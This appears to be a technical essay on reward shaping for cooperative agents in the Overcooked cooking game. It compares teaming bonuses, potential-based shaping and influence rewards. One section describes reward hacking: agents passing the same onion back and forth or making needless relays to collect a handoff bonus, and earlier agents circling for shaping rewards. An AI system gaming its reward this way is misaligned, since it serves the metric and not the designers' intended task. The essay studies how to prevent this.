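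However, the count that measured the improvement was also the reward. If training works, agents should do more of whatever is rewarded, whether or not it is useful. The curves therefore show that agents can learn to produce constructive interdependencies. Showing that they became better teammates would require a separate measure, such as the time each handoff saved or how often the agents accepted help from someone new.

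The experiment did not include COLE, which had cooperated most in self-play. COLE would have been a useful comparison because agents that already pass onions have less to learn from a bonus, and it might lead them to pass onions even when carrying them is quicker.

### Details that are missing

Biswas and colleagues do not say which kitchen they trained the agents in, but it was probably Counter Circuit or another layout where cooperation is optional. The teaming reward stayed flat while agents learned to make soup, which could not have happened in Forced Coordination, where every soup adds at least four constructive interdependencies. A rise in cooperation means more in a kitchen where agents can also work alone.

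It is also unclear whether the bonus went only to the final agent or also to the population of practice partners. If only the final agent received it, its partners had no new reason to pick up what it put down. It could then increase the count only by putting things down for partners that happened to pick them up, or by picking up what its partners put down. If the partners received the bonus too, the whole population may have learned to pass onions. The final agent would then have practised with partners that all cooperate, which makes learning much easier but may prepare it poorly for partners that don't.

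The published account of the bonus runs mentions no repeated runs or measure of variation, such as error bars. Reinforcement learning results often depend, sometimes heavily, on the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. This is a particular concern for rewards of this kind, since *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) found that a direct bonus for handoffs gave unstable results across seeds. The agreement between FCP, MEP and HSP is some reassurance, because a fluke would have to occur three times, but it doesn't show how much any one method's results vary.

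Biswas and colleagues report only one value of α, 0.3, and do not explain why they chose it. They also do not define the size of one unit of teaming reward, so α alone does not determine how large the bonus is. At the same α, a reward of 1 per handoff and a reward of 10 per handoff would give very different incentives.

Biswas and colleagues do not report testing the bonus-trained agents with the scripted cook, the human models or people. They suggest that the bonus could help agents learn to play with a more diverse set of partners, but present this only as a possibility.

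### What an unchanged score can mean

The most favourable explanation for the unchanged task reward is that the extra cooperation didn't slow the agents down. This is plausible because, in self-play, COLE and HSP teams reached the same score in Counter Circuit with very different amounts of cooperation. If passing an onion takes about as long as carrying it around the counter, a bonus can get agents to pass more and carry less without affecting the score.

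But this explanation raises a problem for the original argument for the bonus. Biswas and colleagues describe passing as more efficient than working alone, so agents that learn to pass should score higher, but their score did not visibly rise. The agents may have added too few handoffs to make a difference, or they may have lost the time saved on some handoffs to others that were badly placed or timed. Passing may also have little advantage in this kitchen unless both cooks do it well. The unchanged score therefore suggests that the bonus does not hurt task performance, but it is weak evidence that the bonus helps.

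Another explanation is that the bonus was too small to affect the score. Overcooked normally awards 20 points per soup (*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, 2026). If each constructive interdependence scores 1, then α = 0.3 makes it worth 0.3 points, or 1.5% of a soup. Suppose a team can deliver six soups with both cooks working alone, for 120 points. If the cooks pass every onion but deliver only five soups, they receive 100 points plus 15 × 0.3 = 4.5 for the 15 onions passed, or 104.5 in total. A team that has learned this would not give up a soup to collect the bonus. We would therefore expect competent agents to score the same with such a small bonus, and the unchanged score is little evidence of what a larger one would do.

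Such a small bonus could still increase cooperation by breaking the tie if passing and carrying were otherwise about equally good. It is less clear that it could overcome a shadowed equilibrium, where agents avoid passing because failed attempts lose too much reward. In the invented kitchen example, a cook whose partner receives half the time needs a bonus of more than 4 per completed pass, so 0.3 would be far too small. If a bonus worth 0.3 per handoff did work, the agents were therefore probably close to indifferent between passing and working alone, and shadowing was not the problem. If one unit of teaming reward was much larger than 1, shadowing remains a possible explanation, but the bonus was then larger than α = 0.3 suggests.

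Training may also have been too short for any harm to task performance to appear. It lasted 5 million time steps, whereas *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) describes Overcooked agents that trained for 100 million. Those agents worked in different kitchens with a more complicated scoring system, so they may have needed more practice, but scores may still not have levelled off after 5 million steps. A wasted trip to the central counter hardly matters while agents are still learning to make soup and lose most of their time to basic mistakes, but it could mean one fewer delivery once their routes are nearly perfect.

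The comparison may also have been too coarse to detect a small drop in task performance. Each soup is worth 20 points, which is 17% of the score for a team that delivers six. If a bonus made agents deliver one fewer soup every three rounds, their average score would fall by about 7 points. With a single run per method, normal variation between seeds could easily hide a difference of that size.

Repeating the training with several seeds and a range of weights would separate most of these explanations. If the score stopped improving at the same level with ten times the weight, the extra cooperation would take little or nothing away from the task. If it ended lower, the results would show how much task reward is lost with each additional handoff. A test with the scripted cook would be simpler. If the bonus had taught FCP and HSP agents to accept help, both their count and their score with that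 partner should rise from zero.

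## When does a bonus change which behaviour is best?

A bonus can lead agents to a good strategy sooner, or it can make a different strategy the best one. In the kitchen payoff table, passing onions was already the best outcome, so the bonus only helped agents reach it. If passing had scored less than working alone, a large enough bonus would have led the agents to do the job worse. Potential-based shaping adds rewards without changing which strategy is best.

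### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which rewards a designer can add without changing the best policy. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential. A move from state s to the next state s′ then earns

added reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, the number by which the learner multiplies a reward for each step of delay. An agent gains a bonus when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses about as much when it moves back.

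Klassen (2016), in a presentation of the same title, shows why the loss matters. A bicycle moves along a short track, where each move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A move forward is now worth 2 and a move back −1, so a rider who keeps going forward and back gains a point each time and does best by never arriving. If the bonus is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 with each position, a move forward is still worth 2, but a move back is worth −4, and the round trip loses 2 points, as it did without the bonus. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998, when they rewarded an agent for cycling towards a goal without penalising it for cycling away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

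The proof is a short sum. Without discounting, three moves from s₀ to s₃ earn

(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + (Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these terms cancel. With discounting, the bonuses over N moves add up to γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If the task never ends, the first term shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot influence where it starts, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies and the gaps between them stay the same. As Klassen notes, a nearly optimal policy under the shaped reward is therefore nearly optimal for the task, which is useful because training rarely finds the exact best policy.

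Suppose an onion in a kitchen has a potential of 0 in cook A's hands, 2 on the central counter, 3 in cook B's hands and 4 in the pot. If the cooks pass the onion, they earn a bonus of 2 when A puts it down, 1 when B picks it up and 1 when B puts it in the pot. If A carries it around the counter, they earn all 4 when it goes in the pot. The total bonus is 4 either way, so which route is better still depends on the soup reward, but cooks who pass receive half of the bonus as soon as the onion reaches the counter.

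Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of added reward can make an inferior policy the best one in some task. A designer who knows enough about a particular task may still be able to show that such a bonus is harmless there.

### When the partner is learning too

With two learners, the best policy for each depends on what the other does. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) extended the proof to this case in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*. If the partner's policy is fixed, shaping shifts an agent's total reward by −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does, so its best reply stays the same. This is true for every agent, so the set of equilibria also stays the same. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014), by Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, contains an independent proof that also allows each agent to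 have its own potential.

The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents will reach. Devlin and Kudenko show that potential-based shaping has the same effect on a Q-learner as setting its initial value estimate for every action in state s to Φ(s). These estimates guide its early exploration. A lone Q-learner that explores enough still finds the best policy if the estimates are poor, but more slowly. When several agents learn together, their early exploration can decide which equilibrium they reach.

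Devlin and Kudenko tested this by training Q-learners on a small coordination game for 100,000 episodes, repeating each experiment 100 times. The first agent chooses between a safe path, which earns 9, and a risky one. On the risky path, each agent picks a or b, and they earn 10 if they match and −10 if they don't. The safe path and the two matching outcomes are equilibria.

| Added reward | What the agents learned |
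|---|---|
| None | The best outcome, 10, in 72% of cases |
| Potential that favours matching | The best outcome in 100% of cases |
| Potential that favours mismatching | The safe path, 9 |
| Bonus for mismatching, not potential-based | Mismatching, −10 |

The good potential also worked quickly. After 2,000 episodes, agents trained with it were already more likely to reach the best outcome than unshaped agents ever became. The bad potential did harm only by steering agents to another equilibrium of the original game, which lost them 1 point.

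The last bonus gave 10 points for entering the risky path and 30 for a mismatch. A mismatch was therefore worth 10 + 30 − 10 = 30, while a match was worth 10 + 10 = 20. The agents learned to mismatch, which earned the most reward with the bonus but was the worst behaviour in the game itself.

### Rounds that end

Overcooked rounds stop after a fixed time, and agents can influence the state in which a round ends. That state affects the total shaping reward, which includes γᴺΦ(s_N) for a round of N steps. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that this can change the best policy. In one of his examples, an agent chooses between an end state that earns 100 and one that earns nothing. If their potentials are 10 and 1,000 respectively, the agent prefers the one that earns nothing for any γ above 10/99. He also applies the argument to the coordination game,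 where a high enough potential on the mismatch creates a new equilibrium there if the game stops as soon as the agents have matched or mismatched.

With the onion potentials above, cooks could spend the last seconds of a round putting onions in pots, even though nobody would have time to serve the soup. Grześ solves this by setting the potential of the final state to zero, whatever that state is. The last step then subtracts any potential the cooks have built up.

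### Why a bonus per handoff has no such guarantee

A teaming bonus adds reward for an event, such as a handoff, and never subtracts it later. The bonus can be written as a potential by including a running count of handoffs in the state and setting Φ equal to that count. Ignoring discounting, each handoff then earns 1. But Grześ's condition requires the potential to be zero at the end, so the last step would subtract everything the team had earned from handoffs. The usual teaming bonus omits this subtraction, so the total bonus depends on how many handoffs the agents make, which their policies control.

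A bonus too small to change which outcome is best can still create a bad equilibrium. Suppose a completed pass in the kitchen payoff table brings 5 instead of 10, and the other payoffs stay the same. Without a bonus, passing is not an equilibrium, because a cook who switches to working alone raises the payoff from 5 to 6. With a bonus of 2, a completed pass is worth 7, and neither cook gains by switching alone. Both would still do better if they both worked alone, which is worth 8, but a team that has learned to pass can now get stuck. A bonus above 3 also makes passing the best outcome.

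Sometimes a bonus is meant to change which behaviour is best. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, although both would be better off if they both cooperated. If each player receives the sum of both rewards, mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium. Overcooked agents already share their reward, so there is no such conflict to remove.

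A designer who wants the guarantee can convert a bonus into a potential-based form. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, developed a way to do this for intrinsic motivation, meaning bonuses that encourage an agent to explore. In single-agent tests in two small grid worlds, the method kept the agent from settling on an inferior policy and could speed up training. A converted teaming bonus would still encourage agents to try passing, but they would have no lasting reason to pass unless passing brought in at least as much soup as not passing.

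A designer can also build the potential from a plan. In *Plan-based reward shaping for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Devlin and Kudenko investigated potentials derived from STRIPS, the formalism that Biswas and colleagues use to count interdependencies. For example, the plan could have A pass onions to B, and the potential could rise with each completed step.

*Reputation-Filtered Reward Reshaping* (Raissouni, Bekhti and colleagues, 2025) keeps only part of the guarantee. To encourage agents to stay together, it uses a potential that measures how many teammates are nearby. While the agents are exploring, they receive a reward for approaching teammates but no penalty for leaving them, so the rewards no longer cancel out. The penalties return once exploration is over.

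### How large a bonus makes slower work pay

If a bonus is not potential-based, whether it changes which behaviour is best depends on its size. In an invented kitchen, two cooks need 40 steps per soup if they carry everything themselves and 44 if they pass all three onions over the counter. Each soup earns 20 points. Each pass adds k points to the teaming reward, before the program multiplies that reward by α.

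Carrying earns 20/40 = 0.5 points per step. Passing earns (20 + 3αk)/44. Passing is better when

(20 + 3αk)/44 > 20/40

which simplifies to

3αk > 20 × (44/40 − 1) = 2

Passing takes 4 extra steps per soup. The 2 on the right is the number of points the cooks could have earned by carrying in that time. If the bonus for three passes is more than 2, passing earns more.

The threshold is α = 0.67 if a pass counts for one point (k = 1) and 0.22 if it counts for three. The table shows what happens at α = 0.3 in a 440-step round, in which the cooks can deliver 11 soups by carrying or 10 by passing.

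| Points per pass | Carrying: total reward | Passing: soup reward | Passing: bonus | Passing: total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 220 | 200 | 9 | 209 |
| 3 | 220 | 200 | 27 | 227 |

Carrying is still the best policy when each pass earns one point, but raising the bonus to three points makes passing the best policy, and the team gives up a soup each round to earn it. The training program uses α = 0.3 in both cases.

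The same calculation shows how much delay a bonus can justify. Each step is worth 0.5 points to cooks who carry, so a bonus of 0.3 makes up for a delay of 0.6 steps per pass, and a bonus of 0.9 makes up for 1.8 steps. In this kitchen, each pass causes a delay of 4/3 of a step. At one point per pass, agents have a reason to pass only when passing causes almost no delay.

If passing takes 36 steps instead of 44, it is already the better method, and no positive bonus can change that. A bonus can therefore distort behaviour only in kitchens, or at moments within a round, where a handoff wastes time. The calculation leaves out discounting and assumes that the cooks can do either method reliably. While they are still learning, failed passes lower the value of passing, as in the payoff table.

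The value of α therefore can't be interpreted without the scale of the bonus. Which behaviour is best depends on how αk, the bonus the team receives for one pass, compares with the reward for a soup and the time a pass takes. Biswas and colleagues do not report k, so their experiment could be on either side of a threshold like this one.

### When the task reward changes and the bonus does not

A bonus that is the right size for one task reward can be too large or too small for another. In one kitchen in *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026), a soup with three suitable ingredients earns 20 points and one with two earns 10. The same bonus per pass would be twice as large relative to the 10-point reward.

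*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in social dilemmas, where each agent has its own reward and can gain at the others' expense. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperating agents receive −1 each and two defecting agents receive −2 each. If only one defects, it receives 0 and the other receives −3. An earlier method called MATE encourages cooperation by letting agents exchange tokens of a fixed value, which must be at least 1 in this game. If every reward is five times larger, the dilemma is the same, but the minimum rises to 5 and a token worth 1 is too weak. If the rewards shrink instead, a token worth 1 is stronger than necessary.

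A common way to deal with changing rewards is to normalise them, which means rescaling each batch to a standard size. Altmann and colleagues argue that this steadies learning but does not restore the balance between incentive and reward. Their method, DRIVE, has agents exchange the differences between their rewards instead of fixed amounts, so the amounts exchanged grow and shrink with the rewards. When one agent defects alone, the exchange in effect swaps the two payoffs, so the defector receives −3 and the cooperator 0. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma whose rewards grew steadily during training, DRIVE agents kept cooperating. Agents trained with MATE, or with LIO, which learns its incentives, cooperated when rewards were constant but cooperated less as rewards grew.

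DRIVE would probably do little in Overcooked, because both cooks receive the same reward, so the amounts they exchange would normally be equal and cancel out. The problem of scale still applies, but a designer could avoid it by defining the teaming bonus as a share of what the soup earns, such as 1.5% per pass, instead of a fixed number of points.

### Fading the bonus out

Designers can also gradually reduce the weight of the bonus to zero during training, as Carroll and colleagues did with their rewards for steps such as putting an onion in a pot. The agents continue to learn as the weight falls, and by the end they are learning from task reward alone. If designers instead kept the full bonus until training ended, the finished agents would go on doing whatever had earned the most reward with the bonus included.

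In the worked example with three points per pass, suppose α falls linearly from 0.3 to 0 over training. It drops below the threshold of 0.22 about a quarter of the way through. Carrying is then the better method again, and the agents have the rest of training to return to it. A potential-based bonus does not need to be faded for this purpose, because it never changes the ranking.

Wang, Chuang and colleagues compared agents trained with and without faded rewards. Their paper is mainly about CooT, a system that adapts to a new partner by observing recent rounds. As baselines, they trained MEP and HSP agents with dense rewards, which are small rewards for intermediate steps, and reduced the weight of these rewards over the whole 10 million steps of training. They also trained versions with only the sparse reward for delivered soup. The table gives average scores with unfamiliar partners, over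 three training runs each.

| Kitchen | MEP, sparse only | MEP, faded dense | HSP, sparse only | HSP, faded dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 4.64 | 40.30 | 10.21 | 41.10 |
| Coordination Ring, several recipes | 5.61 | 16.64 | −1.90 | 29.35 |
| Counter Circuit | 2.36 | 1.89 | 8.32 | 21.37 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 133.54 | 127.44 | 130.90 | 134.01 |
| Bothway Coordination | 13.07 | 22.76 | 41.84 | 54.99 |

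Wang and colleagues report overall averages of 41.81 with faded dense rewards and 33.97 without them for MEP, and 56.16 and 38.77 for HSP. The benefit was largest in Coordination Ring, a small kitchen where the cooks easily get in each other's way. It was negligible in Asymmetric Advantages, where the cooks can work independently in separate areas. In Counter Circuit, MEP agents scored about 2 points with or without the dense rewards, or about one soup every ten rounds. In Bothway Coordination, the scores of HSP agents trained on sparse reward had a standard deviation of 37 across the three runs, so their average of 41.84 is a poor guide to any single run.

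These results show that agents can keep skills they learned from temporary rewards after those rewards end. They don't show what fading the rewards contributes, because no group kept the dense rewards at full weight to the end. The dense rewards were also for steps in making soup, not for teamwork. An agent must put ingredients in a pot to deliver soup, so the task reward keeps supporting that skill after the dense rewards end. But where cooperation is optional, an agent can stop passing onions and still deliver soup, so the task reward may not sustain passing.

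Whether the cooks keep passing therefore depends on what passing earns without the bonus. In the original payoff table, if the partner receives 95% of the time when the bonus reaches zero, passing is worth 9.5 and working alone 6.1, so neither cook has a reason to change. If the partner receives only 60% of the time, passing is worth 6 and working alone 6.8, so the team may go back to working alone even though passing together is the best outcome. A bonus of 1.4 would prevent this. It would be safer to reduce the bonus as the partners become reliable than on a fixed timetable.

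If passing and carrying earn the same task reward, fading out the bonus removes the only incentive to pass. The agents may keep passing for a while, but the task reward won't correct them if they stop. The equal self-play scores of COLE and HSP teams suggest that this may well be the case in Counter Circuit. A researcher who wants agents to pass there, perhaps to prepare them for partners who do, would have to keep some of the bonus and accept the risk of wasted steps.

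A team can also lose cooperation during further training when the incentives still support it. In *After Cooperation Is Learned*, Hao, Yue and colleagues (2026) started with agents that already cooperated in two small games, one about exchanging goods and one about keeping a shared resource clean. They then continued the training with all rewards multiplied by a constant, which leaves the equilibria unchanged. Agents lost cooperation more often at higher reward scales if updates from the critic, the part of the learner that estimates future reward, could alter internal features that the policy also used. When Hao and colleagues blocked those updates, cooperation nearly always survived. With other optimisers (the methods that adjust a network's weights), either every version kept cooperating or cooperation failed even without a critic. Both games are social dilemmas, and neither involves a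 faded bonus.

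## How can agents collect the bonus without helping?

Agents game a teaming bonus when they collect it without giving the help the designer wanted to reward. In the cooking game Overcooked, the simplest way to do this is an exchange loop, in which two cooks hand the same onion back and forth and earn a bonus each time. They can also relay onions that one cook could have carried to the pot sooner. In one experiment, a bonus for handoffs cut the average score by about half in one kitchen, which the researchers attributed to exchange loops.

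### The handoff-bonus test

In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja trained teams of three cooks with an extra reward for every handoff, which they counted whenever one cook dropped an item and another picked it up within a short time. They trained other teams without the bonus. Both groups used MAPPO (Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization), a common method in which agents share a critic during training but each acts on its own observations. The table gives average scores over 12 seeds, with standard deviations.

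| Kitchen | No bonus | Handoff bonus | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 105.1 ± 16.8 | 48.0 ± 47.7 | −54% |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 176.7 ± 26.9 | 107.7 ± 80.5 | −39% |

Cooks in these kitchens earn 3 points for each onion they put in a pot, 5 for taking out a finished soup and 20 for delivering it, so a complete three-onion soup earns 34 points. If the scores include the smaller rewards, as they appear to, the Pipeline teams made about three soups per round without the bonus and fewer than one and a half with it.

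The Pipeline result is more surprising because passing is the right strategy there. Onions have to go through a chain of cooks to reach a pot. Sheng and Paleja wrote a simple script that gives each cook its own role and has them pass items down the line. Teams trained without a bonus scored 68% less than this script, so the script scored about 328 points. Agents trained with a bonus for handoffs scored only about 15% as much as the script, even though the bonus should have drawn them towards the same strategy.

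Sheng and Paleja explain that some runs got stuck exchanging items without making progress, while others largely ignored the bonus. They do not report the scores of individual runs or how many handoffs the teams made, but the large standard deviations fit their explanation. If every run had either scored 0 or ignored the bonus and scored the no-bonus average, 46% of the runs in Pipeline and 61% in Asymmetric Advantages would have had to ignore it to produce the reported averages. The standard deviations would then be about 52 and 86, close to the actual 47.7 and 80.5. Other mixtures of scores are possible, but the scores would not vary this much if every run had lost a similar small amount.

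They also do not give the size of the bonus or the length of the time window. They included the handoff bonus as a contrast to their own method, which rewards influence on teammates, and they kept that influence reward to a few thousandths of a point per step, or one or two points over a 400-step round. If the handoff bonus was much larger, its size alone could explain the failures. The experiment shows that a handoff bonus can do serious harm, but not how large the bonus has to be.

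### Why an exchange loop pays

A handoff can take as few as two steps. One cook puts an item on the counter, and the other picks it up on the next step. Two cooks who stay at the counter can therefore complete up to 200 handoffs in a 400-step round. If each handoff earns a bonus b, they can earn up to 200b.

Teams without a bonus earned 105.1 points in Pipeline, so the loop earns more than they did when b is above 0.53. In Asymmetric Advantages, the threshold is 0.88. The loop out-earns even the scripted strategy once b exceeds 1.64. A bonus of 2 is much smaller than the 34 points for a soup, but the loop collects it often enough to earn 34 points in 34 steps, whereas the Pipeline teams needed about 130 steps per soup.

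A smaller bonus can still trap agents early in training, when they are not yet making any soup. A handoff takes only two interactions, while a soup takes at least nine in a workable order. The reward for a handoff also comes almost immediately. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Sheng and Paleja used, a reward 130 steps away keeps only about a quarter of its value. Once two cooks have settled into a loop of handoffs, a cook who stops while the other continues loses the bonus and may not produce any soup. The loop can therefore be an equilibrium even if the team would earn more by cooking.

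Chance probably determines which runs learn to collect the bonus without helping. A cook earns nothing for putting an onion down unless a teammate picks it up, so the habit may never form if the teammates happen to learn something else first. That would explain why some runs ignored the bonus.

Agents can make many unproductive exchanges even without a bonus. If a bonus had rewarded every interdependence in the self-play tests by Biswas and colleagues, MEP teams in Counter Circuit would have received about 90% of it for exchanges that failed the constructive test.

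### Earlier cases of the same problem

Agents exploited extra rewards long before anyone tried to reward teamwork. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal, but it learned to ride in circles. DeepMind (2020) describes a similar case in the boat-racing game Coast Runners. The agent received a reward for hitting green blocks along the track, so its best policy was to circle through the same blocks instead of finishing the race.

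In both cases the agent could return to an earlier position and earn the same reward again. Potential-based shaping prevents this by taking the reward back when the agent returns. *ViStep-RL* (2026) proves that, among rewards that depend only on progress before and after a step, only changes in a potential add up to zero over every possible loop.

Another solution is to give each reward only once. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) describes agents that travelled through a city towards a goal and received early rewards within 200 metres of it. These rewards grew as the agent approached, and at 100 metres they equalled the reward for reaching the goal. To stop agents from collecting them repeatedly by moving around near the goal, the researchers gave an early reward only once at each location, and only if the agent was getting closer. An agent could still earn slightly more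 by taking a longer path. The researchers reported only the rewards for reaching the goal, so that results with and without early rewards would be easier to compare.

A kitchen version of this rule would reward only the first handoff of each onion. Cooks could no longer collect repeated bonuses by passing the same onion back and forth, but they could keep fetching new onions, pass each one once and leave them on the counters until no space remained.

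### What the constructive test prevents

Biswas and colleagues use a stricter test, under which a handoff doesn't count if the object never ends up in a delivered soup or if the agents pass it back and forth. If two cooks swap an onion 200 times and then cook it, none of the handoffs counts.

The test also limits the bonus the cooks can earn per soup. With two cooks, at most five handoffs can count: the three onions, the empty dish and the finished soup. If each scores 1 and α is 0.3, the cooks earn at most 1.5 points of bonus for a soup worth 20.

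This limits how much task reward the cooks can give up for the bonus. Let R and T be the task reward and teaming reward of the policy that is best for the task alone, and R′ and T′ those of the policy that is best with the bonus included. By definition,

R′ + αT′ ≥ R + αT

and therefore

R − R′ ≤ α(T′ − T)

Agents that find the best policy for the combined reward cannot lose more task reward than they gain in bonus. Suppose the cooks can deliver at most six soups in a round. Then T′ is at most 30, and at α = 0.3 the loss is at most 0.3 × 30 = 9 points, less than half a soup. If every exchange counted, T′ could reach 200 in a 400-step round, and the limit would rise to 60 points, or three soups. At α = 3, the limit would be 90 points even with the constructive bonus. A team stuck in a poor equilibrium can lose more than these limits.

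The protection also depends on when the agents receive the bonus. A training program that gives the bonus at pick-up would reward exchange loops just as a plain handoff bonus does, even if researchers later classified those handoffs as non-constructive.

The designer's choice of facts could also make the loop possible again. The example from Biswas and colleagues uses a general fact, that the onion is on the counter. If a designer also recorded which section of counter held the onion, and the program treated that position as part of the onion's state, two cooks could pass an onion back and forth, using a different section each time. Each return would count as a new state, so these handoffs could pass the test as long as someone eventually cooked the onion.

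### Needless relays

Agents can earn the bonus with needless handoffs because the constructive test doesn't measure whether a handoff saves time. Suppose cook A is holding an onion next to an empty pot. Instead of putting the onion in the pot, A puts it on the counter, and cook B walks over, picks it up and puts it in the same pot. The onion ends up in a served soup and never returns to A, so the handoff counts as constructive. If A had used the pot directly, the soup would have been ready sooner, but the cooks would have earned no bonus for that onion.

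This possibility follows from the definition of constructive interdependence. Biswas and colleagues do not report needless relays among the agents they trained with the bonus, but they do not say how much time each handoff saved or wasted. The closest documented parallel is the navigation agent that could earn more by taking a longer path, even though it could no longer profit from circling.

A relay is worthwhile only when the bonus exceeds the value of the lost time, so a small bonus would encourage only relays that waste very little time. The temptation could be greater in larger teams. If A passes an onion to B and B passes it to C, both passes earn a bonus because the onion never returns to an agent who already held it. Such a chain may be the best way to work in Pipeline, but in an open kitchen B could be an unnecessary middleman.

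One way to guard against harmful bonuses is to choose among them by task reward. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, had a language model write programs that gave Overcooked agents extra rewards. They trained a team with each program and selected the programs whose teams earned the most task reward. In four kitchens, teams trained this way scored higher and made more deliveries than teams trained with the game's default rewards.

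This kind of selection should reject a handoff bonus that halves the score. It could still accept an unstable bonus, because the published procedure trains each candidate only once, and some of Sheng and Paleja's runs apparently weren't harmed. It would also miss relays that waste no time. It might reject a bonus that lowers the score by a few points but teaches cooperation that the designer wants for later partners.

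Urgun and Gungor also measure how strongly the agents' actions depend on each other. Two cooks in an exchange loop could score highly on this measure, since each waits for the other's move. But they use the measure only to help the language model revise its programs, and they select which programs to keep by task reward.

### Why the two experiments may disagree

Biswas and colleagues found that agents cooperated more and earned about the same task reward, but Sheng and Paleja found that a handoff bonus lowered the score. Their experiments differ in almost every respect.

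| | Biswas and colleagues | Sheng and Paleja |
|---|---|---|
| What earned the bonus | Constructive interdependencies | Any drop and pick-up within a short time |
| Size of the bonus | α = 0.3, points per handoff unknown | Unknown |
| Cooks | Two | Three |
| Kitchens | Not stated | Pipeline and Asymmetric Advantages |
| Training length | 5 million steps | Not stated for this test; 30 million for the paper's main teams |
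| Training methods | FCP, MEP and HSP | MAPPO |
| Repeated runs | None mentioned | 12 seeds |
| Change in task reward | None visible | −54% and −39% |

The most likely explanation is the difference in what earned the bonus. An exchange loop earns nothing under the constructive test, as long as the program applies the test before it awards the bonus. But the size of the bonus could explain the results just as well. At 0.3 points per handoff, a perfect exchange loop earns 60 points in a 400-step round, less than the no-bonus teams earned in either of Sheng and Paleja's kitchens. A bonus that small might have done little harm even without the constructive test.

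Chance could also have played a part. If Biswas and colleagues ran each of the three methods once, and each run had the 46% to 61% chance of escaping harm estimated above, all three would have escaped harm 10% to 23% of the time.

Team size and layout may matter too. Three cooks form three pairs that could start a loop, and the long chain in Pipeline makes soup harder to discover than handoffs. But the bonus also did harm in Asymmetric Advantages, where early rewards are easier to find. Shorter training is a less likely reason that the first experiment had no loops, because agents can discover loops early. Needless relays might take longer to appear, since they increase reward only when both cooks can already make soup reliably.

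Researchers could settle this by training the same three-cook teams in the same two kitchens with each kind of bonus, using several bonus sizes and at least 12 seeds for each. At each size, both bonuses should give the same number of points per handoff. If only the plain handoff bonus lowered the score, the constructive test would explain the difference. If both lowered it, the size of the bonus, the team or the kitchen would matter more. Recording how long each onion took to reach a pot would also reveal needless relays, which the score and the number of constructive handoffs can't show.

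## What can be rewarded instead of counted handoffs?

A designer who rewards handoffs has to decide in advance what cooperation looks like. Two other approaches specify less in advance. An influence reward rewards an agent for changing what its teammates do next, whether or not an object changes hands. Alternatively, researchers can have a language model write many reward programs and keep the ones that train teams to earn the most task reward.

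### Measuring influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured influence by estimating how a teammate would have behaved if the agent had acted differently. Suppose cook A can either pass an onion or walk off with it, and cook B sees what A does before choosing its own action. The program compares B's action probabilities after A's actual choice with B's average over everything A might have done:

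influence of action a = sum over B's actions b of p(b | a) × log₂(p(b | a) / p(b))

Here p(b | a) is the probability that B takes action b after A takes action a, and p(b) is that probability averaged over A's actions. Suppose A passes half the time, and B goes to the counter with probability 0.9 after a pass and 0.1 otherwise. The average is 0.5, so a pass scores 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.53. If B ignored A, the score would be 0.

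The average of this score over A's choices is the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which measures how much knowing one action helps predict the other. It is 0 when the actions are independent. If each agent has two equally likely actions, it reaches its maximum of 1 when one action fully determines the other.

Jaques and colleagues tested the influence reward in two games where five agents collect apples. In Cleanup, someone has to clean a river before apples will grow, and in Harvest, apples stop growing back if agents pick them too quickly. Teams of standard agents collected 89 points in Cleanup and 485 in Harvest, while teams with the basic influence reward collected 190 and 1,073. Some of the gain came from agents seeing each other's actions, but teams that could see them and earned no influence reward scored lower than teams that earned it.

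In one Cleanup team, the agent with the influence reward moved only to go after apples, so teammates could learn from its movements about apples they couldn't see. In a simpler test, an agent could eat apples or free a teammate from a box. Agents trained with the influence reward opened the box in 88% of rounds, while those trained without it never did.

These agents did not share a reward, as Overcooked agents do, so some of the benefit may have come from overcoming selfishness.

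### Why influence need not help

In the example above, walking off with the onion also scores 0.53, because it changes B's behaviour as much as passing does. A cook who blocks a corridor and forces a partner to turn back would also have a lot of influence. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence may not be cooperative. They expect this to be less of a problem when agents influence each other through messages, since a listener trained only on task reward can ignore a useless message.

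*PMIC* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2022) found that rewarding mutual information can also lock a team into a poor form of cooperation. Two agents each chose one of three targets to rescue. If they chose the same target, they received 11, 7 or 5, depending on the target. If one chose the best target and the other chose the second-best, they lost 30. Two existing methods that maximise mutual information settled on the inferior targets more often than the paper's own method, also called PMIC. Agents rescuing an inferior target could score even higher on the existing methods' measures of coordination than agents rescuing the best one. PMIC instead sorts past rounds by task reward, then strengthens the dependence found in good rounds and weakens it in bad ones.

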